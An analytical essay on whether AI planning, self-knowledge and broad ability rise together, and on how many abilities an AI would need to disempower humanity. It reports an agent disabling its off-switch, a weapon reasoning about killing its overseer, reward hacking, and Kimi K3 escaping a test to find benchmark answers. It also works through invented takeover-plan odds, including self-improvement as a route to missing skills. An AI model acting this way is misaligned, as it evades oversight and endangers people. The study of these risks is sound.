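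If a planner can work with a small model, developers might be able to keep it safe by leaving power out of that model. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model needs to capture only the properties of its environment that matter for its purpose. This works for AlphaGo, which cannot plan to stop anyone from unplugging it because its model does not include the possibility of being unplugged.

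Garfinkel's example of an autonomous weapon shows why this might fail elsewhere. The weapon must not work out that killing its overseer would prevent a shutdown, but to do its job it has to know that dead soldiers stop giving orders and that broken radios stop transmitting. These general rules also apply to its overseer, who is a person with a radio, so the weapon's makers would have to keep the rules and somehow block one use of them.

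Designers could leave the overseer out of the weapon's model, but then the weapon might kill the overseer by accident. Or they could leave out that the weapon can be switched off. This seems more promising, but if the weapon has to plan for damage and lost contact, its model must already include the possibility that it stops working, and it might not take much to add that a person can cause this.

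Garfinkel thought the difficulty of preventing strategic awareness depended on where the planning comes from. If planning emerges in training without being designed, he expected such awareness to be very hard to prevent in some circumstances. If engineers design the planning deliberately, he was less confident that the threatening kinds of awareness were unavoidable, but still thought they would probably be very difficult to avoid. AlphaGo belongs to the second case, since its makers designed its search and chose what it searches over.

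Language models are closer to the first case, and Carlsmith's doubts about training on internet text apply to them. Suppose a developer deletes every document about switching off AI systems. The remaining text still includes the facts that computers need electricity to work and that people can cut it off. A system that can combine these facts can work out that people can stop an AI system by cutting its power. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove so much text that the system would no longer be good at the ordinary tasks people wanted it for.

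Ignorance can also make a system look safer than it is. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the off-switch grid to language models without explaining the rules. One model got a nearly perfect safety score because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect. It walked into the square and, after the interruption, concluded that it had picked up the object. A model that behaves well for this reason might stop once someone explains what the square does.

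Developers may not need to keep a system ignorant if they can make it reject harmful plans that it knows how to carry out. Garfinkel suggested that a system might simulate killing its user, predict the result correctly and rate the plan very badly whatever else it achieved. Most people react this way to the thought of murder. Carlsmith called this possibility one of his main sources of optimism, though he wasn't sure that such an aversion would survive large increases in ability. If it did, a system could have full strategic awareness and still not be a threat. Keeping a system ignorant has the advantage of not depending on its motives, but it seems practical mainly for systems whose work has little to do with people.

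### What varied training favours

One hypothesis is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, training a system on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A simple count makes the hypothesis plausible. Suppose training consists of 10,000 practice attempts. If they are divided equally among ten tasks, a trick that helps with only one task is useful in 1,000 attempts, but if they are divided among a thousand tasks, it is useful in only ten. A strategy that helps with every task is useful in all 10,000 either way, so its advantage over such tricks grows as training becomes more varied.

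One such strategy is to work out what criteria the person or program giving the rewards uses. This takes some understanding of one's overseers, which is close to situational awareness and could be a step towards strategic awareness. If the hypothesis is right, broad training would encourage both wide competence and an interest in whoever controls the rewards, so the two would tend to appear together. Seeking reward differs from seeking power over people, although power might be a way to get more reward.

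Narrow training would not necessarily prevent an agent from learning to disable its off-switch. An A2C agent trained on a single grid learned to do this because it increased the agent's reward on that grid. A developer who trains a specialised system in a simulation of its workplace would have to check whether the simulation contains a similar opportunity.

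## Whether planning, self-knowledge and broad ability rise together in current models

If varied training produces both planning and broad competence, the two should rise together in language models, whose training is far more varied than that of an agent on a grid. The causal version of the claim, that developers who build a good planner will also get a broadly able system, predicts roughly the same thing. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, give some idea of how closely these abilities have moved together so far.

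### One number for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to describe each of 179 models with a single number. They collected 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, in subjects such as coding, mathematics and science, and fitted this formula:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ controls how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula cannot represent a model that is excellent at coding but poor at mathematics, so it would fit badly if many models were like that.

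The formula fitted well. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. These figures slightly overstate the fit, because Ho and colleagues had used the same scores to estimate each model's capability.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses much the same data by another method, principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

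Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for two of different kinds, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore tends to predict its rank on a different kind of benchmark almost as well as its rank on another of the same kind.

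Much of this agreement probably arises because benchmark collections mix old models with new ones, and a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything. Similarly, across a primary school, children with bigger feet know more words because they are older, but foot size predicts very little within a single class. Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates raises the correlations, and that rankings might differ more from one benchmark to another if only recent models were included.

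### Where agents differ from the general trend

Epoch AI's analysis also found a second, much smaller component of borderline statistical significance. It gives positive weight to benchmarks where a model acts as an agent, by doing office work, operating a computer or running a factory in the video game Factorio. It gives negative weight to benchmarks that test understanding video, predicting physical events from pictures, and very hard mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

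Ho and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their formula's errors. On a benchmark of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted from its general capability, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Of the benchmarks in these collections, the agent benchmarks come closest to testing Carlsmith's agentic planning, because they require a model to choose a series of actions and deal with the results. So the ability most like planning departs most clearly from the general trend, though the departure is small. The component measures how well a model performs as an agent relative to its general capability, so a low score doesn't mean the model is a poor agent. GPT-5 was among the five lowest scorers, but it has the highest general capability in Ho and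 colleagues' list of notable models.

### How long a task models can finish

Another approach is to measure how long a task a model can complete, since longer tasks usually leave more room for planning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls its measure the 50% time horizon. If a model has a horizon of two hours, it has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need only a few minutes. METR assumes that the chance of success falls with the length of the task along another S-shaped curve:

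$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

In this formula, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ is about 0.6 on METR's software and research tasks. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes should succeed at about 65% of tasks that take a person 50 minutes, 35% of those that take 200 minutes, and 23% of those that take 400 minutes.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for nine existing benchmarks and added data on Tesla's self-driving software. The results describe the best systems of early 2025:

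| Domain | 50% time horizon | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, mathematics contests and science questions | From 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not comparable, because METR used a different method | About 20 months |

No domain had clearly stopped improving exponentially, but time horizons differed greatly between domains. If a horizon doubles every four months, a 40- to 100-fold gap takes 21 to 27 months to close, which matches METR's remark that computer use was about two years behind. Two abilities can therefore improve at the same rate while one is still too weak for tasks of a length that the other handles easily.

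The gap in computer use may be weak evidence about planning. On one of the two computer benchmarks, misplaced mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures. A model can know what to do next and still misclick because of poor perception or control. METR doubted, however, that this explained the weak results on the other benchmark.

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and found that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, and METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is probably the best evidence that skill at long tasks rises with general ability. Richens and colleagues' theorem also gives some reason to expect broadly competent agents to have the world models that planning needs. But horizons and capability scores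 both rise steadily over time, which explains part of the correlation between them.

Measurements have become less precise as the models have improved. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. In the same note, METR also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because METR had too few tasks of that length.

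Abilities are uneven even within one domain. METR reports that on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Summarizing its ability as a two-hour time horizon hides this variation.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models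 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, and a computer can check whether code runs or a sum is right much more easily than whether a research direction was wise. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of interviews it conducted, makes the same point about strategic decisions, whose results can take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to a particular action. Gaining power over people involves many such decisions, so a model could become an excellent planner of software projects well before it became a good political strategist, even if both abilities kept improving.

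### The profile behind an AGI score

The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* come from a standard theory of human intelligence, and its benchmark for comparison is a well-educated adult. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Their points for each ability, out of 10, were:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
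| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Seven of the ten abilities improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which fits the idea of a general factor, but the gains were very unequal. Reasoning rose from 0 to 7 points, while the ability to store new long-term memories stayed at 0. That ability is close to what people mean by general intelligence when they define it as learning. By that definition, GPT-5 had hardly improved on GPT-4, at least after training, although it could do far more.

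The total hides this. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything from one session to the next should count as generally intelligent, when it could still earn 9 points for excellent processing speed. He notes that models compensate by using very long inputs or looking things up, which he regards as faking a memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to an ordinary average because great strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores before taking a root, so GPT-5's single zero would reduce its total from 57% to zero.

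The profile also leaves out planning in Carlsmith's sense. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this definition of AGI excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether answering prompts well is enough. A model could score 100% without ever pursuing an objective of its own, so the rise from 27% to 57% does not directly show whether planning rose too.

Newer proposals also use profiles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) would compare each system with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, and distinguishes scoring above the median person on all ten from scoring in the top 1% on all ten. It illustrates the method with three invented systems. The uneven results on judgement in METR's November tests suggest that 2026 models are still much weaker in some abilities than in others, though possibly not in the same ones as GPT-5.

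### Garfinkel's test for planning

In 2021 it was unclear whether planning would ever emerge in a neural network that nobody had designed to plan. Garfinkel doubted that it would in the simplest kind, a feedforward network, in which information passes from input to output once. He wrote on Open Philanthropy's form that a system that plans must be able to get better at some tasks without any new experience. For example, a person with several errands may take a poor route if she leaves at once, but a better one if she first thinks for ten minutes. A network whose connections have stopped changing seemed to him unable to improve in this way. He thought the most relevant evidence would be models that performed dramatically better with more "time to think".

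Developers have since built such models. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its connections stay fixed as it writes, but it reads what it has already written, so each step can build on earlier ones. Garfinkel had allowed that a very basic loop of this kind might be enough for planning to emerge.

Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1.77 and that of o1, one of the first reasoning models, at 2.28. That difference is nearly what the best models usually gain in a year. In data running to late 2025, every model that set a new record for general capability after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is imperfect because their training also differed in other ways. Reasoning models also can't fully explain the faster progress, since the rate had roughly doubled in spring 2024, some months before they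 arrived.

Models have therefore met Garfinkel's condition, but this does not establish planning. Most people do long multiplication better with a pencil and five minutes, yet multiplication involves no plan to change anything. Carlsmith's definition also requires a system to choose actions by modelling their effects. He told Garfinkel that even a fixed feedforward network could do this by running simulations internally. A reasoning model does not meet this standard by checking a proof, but it comes much closer when it considers three ways to repair a program, predicts which will break something else, and picks another.

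This planning is closer to the emergent kind that worried Garfinkel than to AlphaGo's, because developers let the models write at length and rewarded correct answers but didn't program a search procedure.

Giving language models more time to think raised their scores in many subjects at once, which suggests that deliberation and broad ability reinforce each other in these models. But AlphaGo also plays better with more time to search, and it can only play Go. The language models' gains therefore do not show that a system must be broad to benefit from thinking time.

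### Taking hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Correlations between models that differ in many ways are hard to interpret. A developer who changes only one thing provides better evidence, and the Chinese company Moonshot came close to doing this in October 2026. It planned to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that anyone could download and run it. To limit misuse, it first removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training.

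Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two generations share the same base and differ mainly in later training, where Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Most of the skill at hacking apparently came with that general training. This makes sense, because learning to find and repair faults in programs teaches much of what it takes to exploit them. Anthropic's Mythos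 Preview had likewise become good at security without being trained for it.

The same skills did not rise together in the predecessor, Kimi K3, which did well on general benchmarks but poorly on hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

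The Decoder offers a possible explanation. An American official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of one of Anthropic's models. Because Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, those outputs would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but few examples of serious hacking. If that is right, the missing examples left a large gap in K3's hacking ability but only a small one in its successor's. The link between general skill and hacking would then depend on the training method, and it seems to have tightened as Moonshot relied more on practice and less on imitation. However, the explanation rests on an accusation, and K3.1 Pro's additional training might have taught it more about security than Moonshot realised.

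Moonshot's experience suggests that a developer who trains a broadly capable model will get a capable hacker, even while trying to avoid it. The causal claim that the criteria lead to general intelligence needs the reverse, that a developer who wants a capable hacker will get a broadly capable model. Moonshot did not try to remove history, medicine and literature from the training while keeping the hacking. If someone did, and the hacking score barely fell, that would be evidence that specialists are feasible.

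### Self-knowledge

The main benchmarks in Epoch AI's general component test science, coding, mathematics, games and reasoning. None measures whether a model knows what it is or can tell whether someone is testing it. The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* don't include this either. The general component therefore doesn't show whether situational awareness rises with other abilities, let alone whether strategic awareness does.

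Models' knowledge of how much they know has seemed to lag behind their other abilities. UK AISI reports that models which match experts in parts of mathematics and coding still give wrong answers with great confidence. It adds that the cause might not be a lack of ability, since training may have rewarded confident answers or a model may be deceiving people on purpose. Knowing the limits of one's knowledge is also different from knowing that one is an AI in a test, and a model could have the second without the first.

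Kimi K3 is an example of the second kind. According to Constantin, it drew attention in August 2026 by escaping from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. K3 presumably recognised that it was being tested and that the answers existed elsewhere, which is a fair amount of situational awareness for a model that later looked weak at hacking compared with its successor. This single incident doesn't show whether K3 had any wider understanding of power.

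The incident also points to a flaw in the measurements. If models that recognise a test can sometimes get the answers by cheating, self-knowledge raises their scores without changing the ability the test is supposed to measure. Self-knowledge and ability would then appear to rise together even if only self-knowledge had risen. METR guards against this by using software and several human reviewers to look for runs in which a model cheated, and by correcting the scores. Benchmarks without such checks may exaggerate the connection, particularly for the most capable models.

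### What correlation can show

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. A developer who wanted to build a specialised planner in the contingent world could pay for only planning and the few other skills she wanted. In the deep world, she could not get planning without broad ability.

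The evidence is divided between the deep and contingent worlds. Early language models, trained simply to predict text, outperformed specialised programs at many language tasks, which fits the deep world. So does most of what happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Anthropic's hard work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would make little sense if one general ability were enough for all of them. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world on these grounds but calls the Claudiness component weak evidence.

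Both views could be partly right. Closely related abilities, such as programming and hacking, seem hard to separate, but distant ones, such as programming and seeing, can arrive years apart. If so, whether a model has strategic awareness depends on how closely its other abilities are related to it. A model that can negotiate, manage people and predict how organisations react probably has most of what it needs to understand power, while one that can only prove theorems may not.

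A more basic limit is that nearly all the systems in these studies are general-purpose models, so a correlation among them does not show that planning requires broad ability. Similarly, if the fastest runners among decathletes, who train for ten events, also threw the javelin furthest, that would not show that a sprinter needs a strong throwing arm. AlphaGo does not appear in Epoch AI's data because it cannot attempt any of the benchmarks. A specialised planner would be missing for the same reason, however good it was at its own task.

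High correlations between planning and broad ability make it reasonable to expect the next general model to plan better if it is better at most other things. They cannot show that planning would disappear without broad ability, because the studies include no system whose broad ability was removed.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data, to see whether the scores still follow the general factor. If they did, that would favour the deep world, although outsiders rarely know what that data contains. A more direct experiment would use the same computing power to train each of two systems to plan in one area of human life, such as negotiating contracts. One would learn from general text first and the other only from negotiations. If the narrow system fell far behind, that would support the causal claim for this kind of planning. If it kept up,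 the correlation between breadth and planning would be due more to developers' choices about what to build than to what planning requires.

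## How many kinds of ability disempowering humanity takes

If developers did build a planner with only one or two skills, its danger would depend partly on the outcome being considered. A system that could only hack might empty bank accounts worldwide but have no way to hold on to power once governments reacted.

### Three sizes of outcome

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who give a probability of "doom" from AI mean human extinction, while others include lesser outcomes. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises are more specific and describe two different outcomes, both far worse than anything AI systems have done so far.

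Serious damage can fall well short of either. RAND, an American research institute, argued in July 2026 that AI misbehaviour, from minor mistakes to physical damage, would become a normal risk for businesses and governments. A single skill is enough for harm on this scale, since human criminals often cause it with only one.

The fourth premise requires roughly a trillion dollars of damage in total from all the APS systems that seek power. A million break-ins that each did a million dollars of damage would be enough. Many copies of one system could conceivably do this with a single skill, and they wouldn't have to keep anything they took.

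The fifth premise requires practically all of humanity to lose power permanently. Even enormous damage need not amount to disempowerment, since a pandemic could kill millions of people and leave the survivors in charge. Disempowerment also doesn't require much violence. Carlsmith notes that an AI system might gain most of its power peacefully, by providing valuable goods and services.

On Open Philanthropy's form, Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise, that trillion-dollar failures would occur, assuming that the earlier premises hold. He remarked that a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of damage and that terrorists don't have powerful AI yet. But he gave the fifth premise, that such failures would grow into permanent disempowerment, only 20%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

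### Why opposition calls for breadth

A system can finish doing damage before anyone reacts, but to keep control it has to withstand whatever people do afterwards, and they can respond in areas it wasn't trained for. Suppose the hacking program from the earlier example has taken over half the world's servers. Companies can go back to paper, governments can cut off the electricity, courts can freeze accounts, and engineers can build new machines that never connect to the old ones. To stay in control, the program would have to deal with power stations, courts and factories, although its makers trained it only for networks.

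An idea in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) suggests that the need for breadth comes mainly from this resistance. *Superintelligence 8* summarises his account of which abilities would let a "wise singleton" eventually take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton has no internal conflicts and no opponents, and a wise one is patient and careful about risks to its existence. Human intelligence would be enough, and so would some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas. Without opponents to exploit its weaknesses, the singleton has time to work around them.

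Carlsmith also argues that a system's success depends on the opposition it faces. He expects that when APS systems operate, the world will be much better than it was in 2021 at detecting and stopping misbehaving AI, partly because people will have AI to help them. He adds that a system can be far better than the best individual worker and still be no match for the best organisations with the best technology. Some corrections would be easy, such as shutting down a system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet. After a frightening failure, governments might ban whole classes of system, and he notes that people have already held back from human cloning and from building much of the nuclear power they could have.

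He lists eleven things that could affect an attempt to gain power: self-improvement, secrecy, hacking, computing power, money, automated infrastructure, human labour, social influence, new technology, coordination between copies, and the capacity to destroy. He doesn't claim a system needs all of them, and some can replace others. For example, a system that controls automated factories needs fewer human workers, and one with enough money can pay people it can't persuade.

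The range of abilities an AI needs to carry out a plan therefore depends on the world as well as the plan. To control lorries and power stations that people operate, an AI hacker has to persuade, pay or frighten those people, but if networked machines do the work, hacking alone might be enough. Carlsmith expects much more automation by the time APS systems exist, which would make an AI that specialises in hacking more dangerous than it would be today.

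Better defences could have the opposite effect. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a January workshop whose participants expected AI to help defenders find and fix software flaws, but also to strengthen impersonation and other attacks on people's trust. If they are right, a system that can only break software will find fewer openings over time, while one that can also deceive people will find more. They also thought AI had so far changed attackers' methods only gradually, because stolen passwords and known flaws still worked well.

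RAND has studied how many abilities an AI would need to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and found that extinction would be hard but not impossible to cause. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would still have to find and kill them.

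Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail without any one of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it

The last three are abilities, and they have little in common. A brilliant designer of viruses might have none of them.

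Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that anyone who already controls a population can easily kill it, even with simple technology, and that an AI in control would be in no hurry. That seems right, and it makes loss of control the decisive step. But taking control is still just as hard for a specialist AI, which would have to command physical systems and deal with people while they could fight back.

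### Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith on defence

Aschenbrenner was optimistic about the fifth premise because he saw society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. On Open Philanthropy's form, he described China as a powerful, misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He was quite worried about China, but he expected its rivals to restrain it, just as laws and markets restrain Amazon. He expected a misaligned AI system to face similar restraint, because it would appear among many other capable systems.

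Besides narrow AI for cyber defence, Aschenbrenner relied on two physical obstacles. An AI trying to take over would need a large share of the world's computing power, and governments could stop it by using the navy to intercept chip shipments or by firing missiles at data centres. It would also need to control every major military. He thought it particularly implausible that rival countries would put the same or very similar systems in charge of their forces, or that an American and a Chinese military AI would cooperate after being built to fight each other.

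Carlsmith replied that humanity could be disempowered without any single system winning. People compete with one another and nobody rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in it. He imagined many powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website and strong enough to hold off the others. If people could no longer compete with any of them, humanity would be disempowered even if the balance of power among the systems was stable. Rivalry between AI systems helps only if it leaves people, and the tools they control, strong enough to influence what happens.

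This reply also bears on breadth, because the fifth premise adds up the gains of all the power-seeking systems. One specialist might take over computer networks while another took over financial markets. People would lose both, even if neither system shared its gains with the other or knew that it existed. But specialists that don't cooperate leave gaps, and people could use whatever they still controlled, such as armies and farms, to recover the rest. To make the loss permanent, the specialists would together need to cover most of the important fields.

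The two men were partly talking about different things when they discussed using AI systems to fight other AI systems. Carlsmith objected that a misaligned planner would be unreliable in such a fight, and that anyone who wanted it to win would be tempted to give it more resources and freedom. That objection doesn't apply to a defensive program that doesn't plan. Carlsmith granted that such programs would help a great deal if they stopped misaligned systems from hacking. He expected APS systems to have an advantage over them, but he admitted that this was not guaranteed and wrote that it would be a big source of comfort if they had none.

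He was also less confident about computing power. Training a system takes far more of it than running one, so an escaped system could be a serious threat with a small share of the world's supply. It might deceive people into giving it access, or buy or steal access, and the officials who could intervene might not be sure anything was wrong. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that supports the last point. Participants acted as senior American security officials advising on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to establish who was responsible.

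Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looked at what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had already spread around the world. Vermeer left out strikes on power supplies and computing centres, the nearest thing to Aschenbrenner's missiles, because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale. That left three options:

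- **Electromagnetic pulses** from nuclear explosions high above the ground might destroy electronics. Covering the mainland United States with a strong enough pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, a building with metal walls could weaken the pulse tenfold, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions for an attack.
- **Shutting down the internet** would disrupt services that people depend on, and would probably not be complete.
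- **Releasing another AI to hunt the first** might not work, and people could lose control of the hunter too.

Vermeer concluded that none of these was likely to be reliable and that preventing the situation mattered most. But the AI in this scenario can already affect physical systems and survive without human maintenance, so it has much of the breadth in question. The study shows that people would have poor options late in a contest with such a system, which is compatible with Aschenbrenner's view that they would stop a weaker one much earlier. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses another, more hopeful RAND paper, which argues that engineers can design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure even from a superintelligence.

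Carlsmith generally thought that defences of this kind are a temporary fix, if they work at all. People might keep up with misaligned systems by building equally capable aligned ones, or they might rely on other advantages, such as security tools, armies and control of chips. He thought relying on those other advantages would eventually fail if the most capable systems kept improving and nobody learned how to align them.

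Most of Carlsmith's replies rely on the AI having another skill, such as persuasion, that a system limited to hacking lacks. This supports the claim that the fifth premise, unlike the fourth, is mostly about systems or groups of systems with many abilities.

The number of abilities needed to disempower humanity also affects how much warning people can expect. Aschenbrenner imagined a frightening failure that led to a moratorium on such systems. Carlsmith doubted this, partly because he thought few systems would be capable enough to frighten the whole world into a moratorium but not capable enough to succeed. But if success requires many kinds of ability, there could be many such systems, because a very good specialist could do terrible damage and still fail. A strategically aware specialist, however, might predict that it would fail and wait until its position improved.

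### An invented plan with eight steps

An invented example shows how opposition and breadth are connected. Suppose a plan to take permanent control has eight necessary steps, each in a different field, such as hacking, persuasion or manufacturing. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is the product of the chances for each step.

| Who attempts the plan | Chance at each step | Calculation | Chance of success |
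|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist | 0.99 in two fields, 0.5 in six | $0.99^2 \times 0.5^6$ | 1.5% |
| A generalist | 0.9 in all eight | $0.9^8$ | 43% |
| The specialist, with outside help in four weak fields | 0.99 in two, 0.9 in four, 0.5 in two | $0.99^2 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.5^2$ | 16% |
| The specialist, with a plan that needs only its two strong fields | 0.99 in both | $0.99^2$ | 98% |

The generalist is about 28 times as likely to succeed as the specialist, even though it is worse at the specialist's own two skills. The specialist can make up part of the difference with help from other programs or from people. But it does best of all if it can find a plan that avoids its weak fields.

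The first and last rows describe the same specialist before and after people respond. Its two-step plan starts with a 98% chance of success. Each time people respond in a field where it is weak, they add a step it has only a 50% chance of passing, which halves its overall chance. Six such responses reduce that chance to 1.5%. A generalist that started with the same two-step plan would still have a 43% chance after six responses. So the specialist's prospects depend mainly on how many effective responses people can make, in fields it didn't choose, before it finishes, and they may not manage any if its plan takes only an afternoon.

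The result also depends on how bad the specialist is at its weak skills. A 0.8 chance of success in each of the six weak fields would raise its overall chance to 26%, while a 0.1 chance in each would reduce it to about one in a million. A system trained on a broad range of text might have at least some ability in every field.

The specialist's chance also depends heavily on whether the steps are independent. If all six weak steps depended on whether governments were too distracted by a war to react, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance would be 49% instead of 1.5%. Real fields are probably linked in this way to some extent, because a system that disabled telephones and payments would make every other response harder. The links can also work against the system, since one discovery could alert everyone at once.

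The table assumes one attempt at each step. With three attempts at each, the specialist's chance would rise to 45%, slightly more than the generalist's chance with one. A program that copies itself might get many attempts at breaking into a computer, but people who have just stopped an attempt to seize a factory will probably guard it better afterwards.

The example can't show whether there is a plan for permanent control that needs only two fields. Two-field plans that would do serious damage are easy to imagine, but one that takes power from practically everyone and keeps it is much harder to describe. People's failure to think of one is only limited evidence that none exists, because Carlsmith warns that nobody can predict all the strategies open to a more capable system. He also warns against assuming that such a system has every physically possible ability.

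### One skill that buys the others

A specialist AI might not need a plan that spans two fields if one of its skills could help it acquire the others it needs. Bostrom's six "superpowers" are intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Intelligence amplification, the ability to make oneself or one's successors more intelligent, is special because an AI that is good enough at AI research could build its own social skills. *Superintelligence 8* describes a takeover scenario of Bostrom's in which an AI first helps its developers improve it, then does most of the improving itself and perhaps develops all the superpowers it lacked. It starts secretly preparing to act against people only after that.

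Other skills might work similarly. One participant in *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an AI extraordinarily good at manipulation could get human researchers to improve it, and that an AI good at hacking could steal the money to pay them. But the hacking AI would also need roughly human-level social skills, and either plan might meet resistance early.

AI research avoids that problem, because developers want better AI and would supply the computers, data and electricity themselves. The specialist would acquire its missing skills with people's help, before any contest began. In the invented example, if successful research raised the chance of success in each of the six weak fields from 0.5 to 0.9, the eight-step plan would have a 52% chance of working. Even if failed research left the plan no chance, the specialist would do better to try research first as long as it had more than about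 a 3% chance of succeeding.

In 2021, Aschenbrenner made an exception for this kind of case. He thought catastrophe depended on either long-term deception by many systems at once or "foom", a sudden explosion in one system's abilities. Three years later, he argued in the "From AGI to Superintelligence" chapter of *Situational Awareness* that a rapid explosion was likely: "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." AI researchers read papers, think of ideas, run experiments and interpret the results on a computer, so the work doesn't require robots or a biology laboratory.

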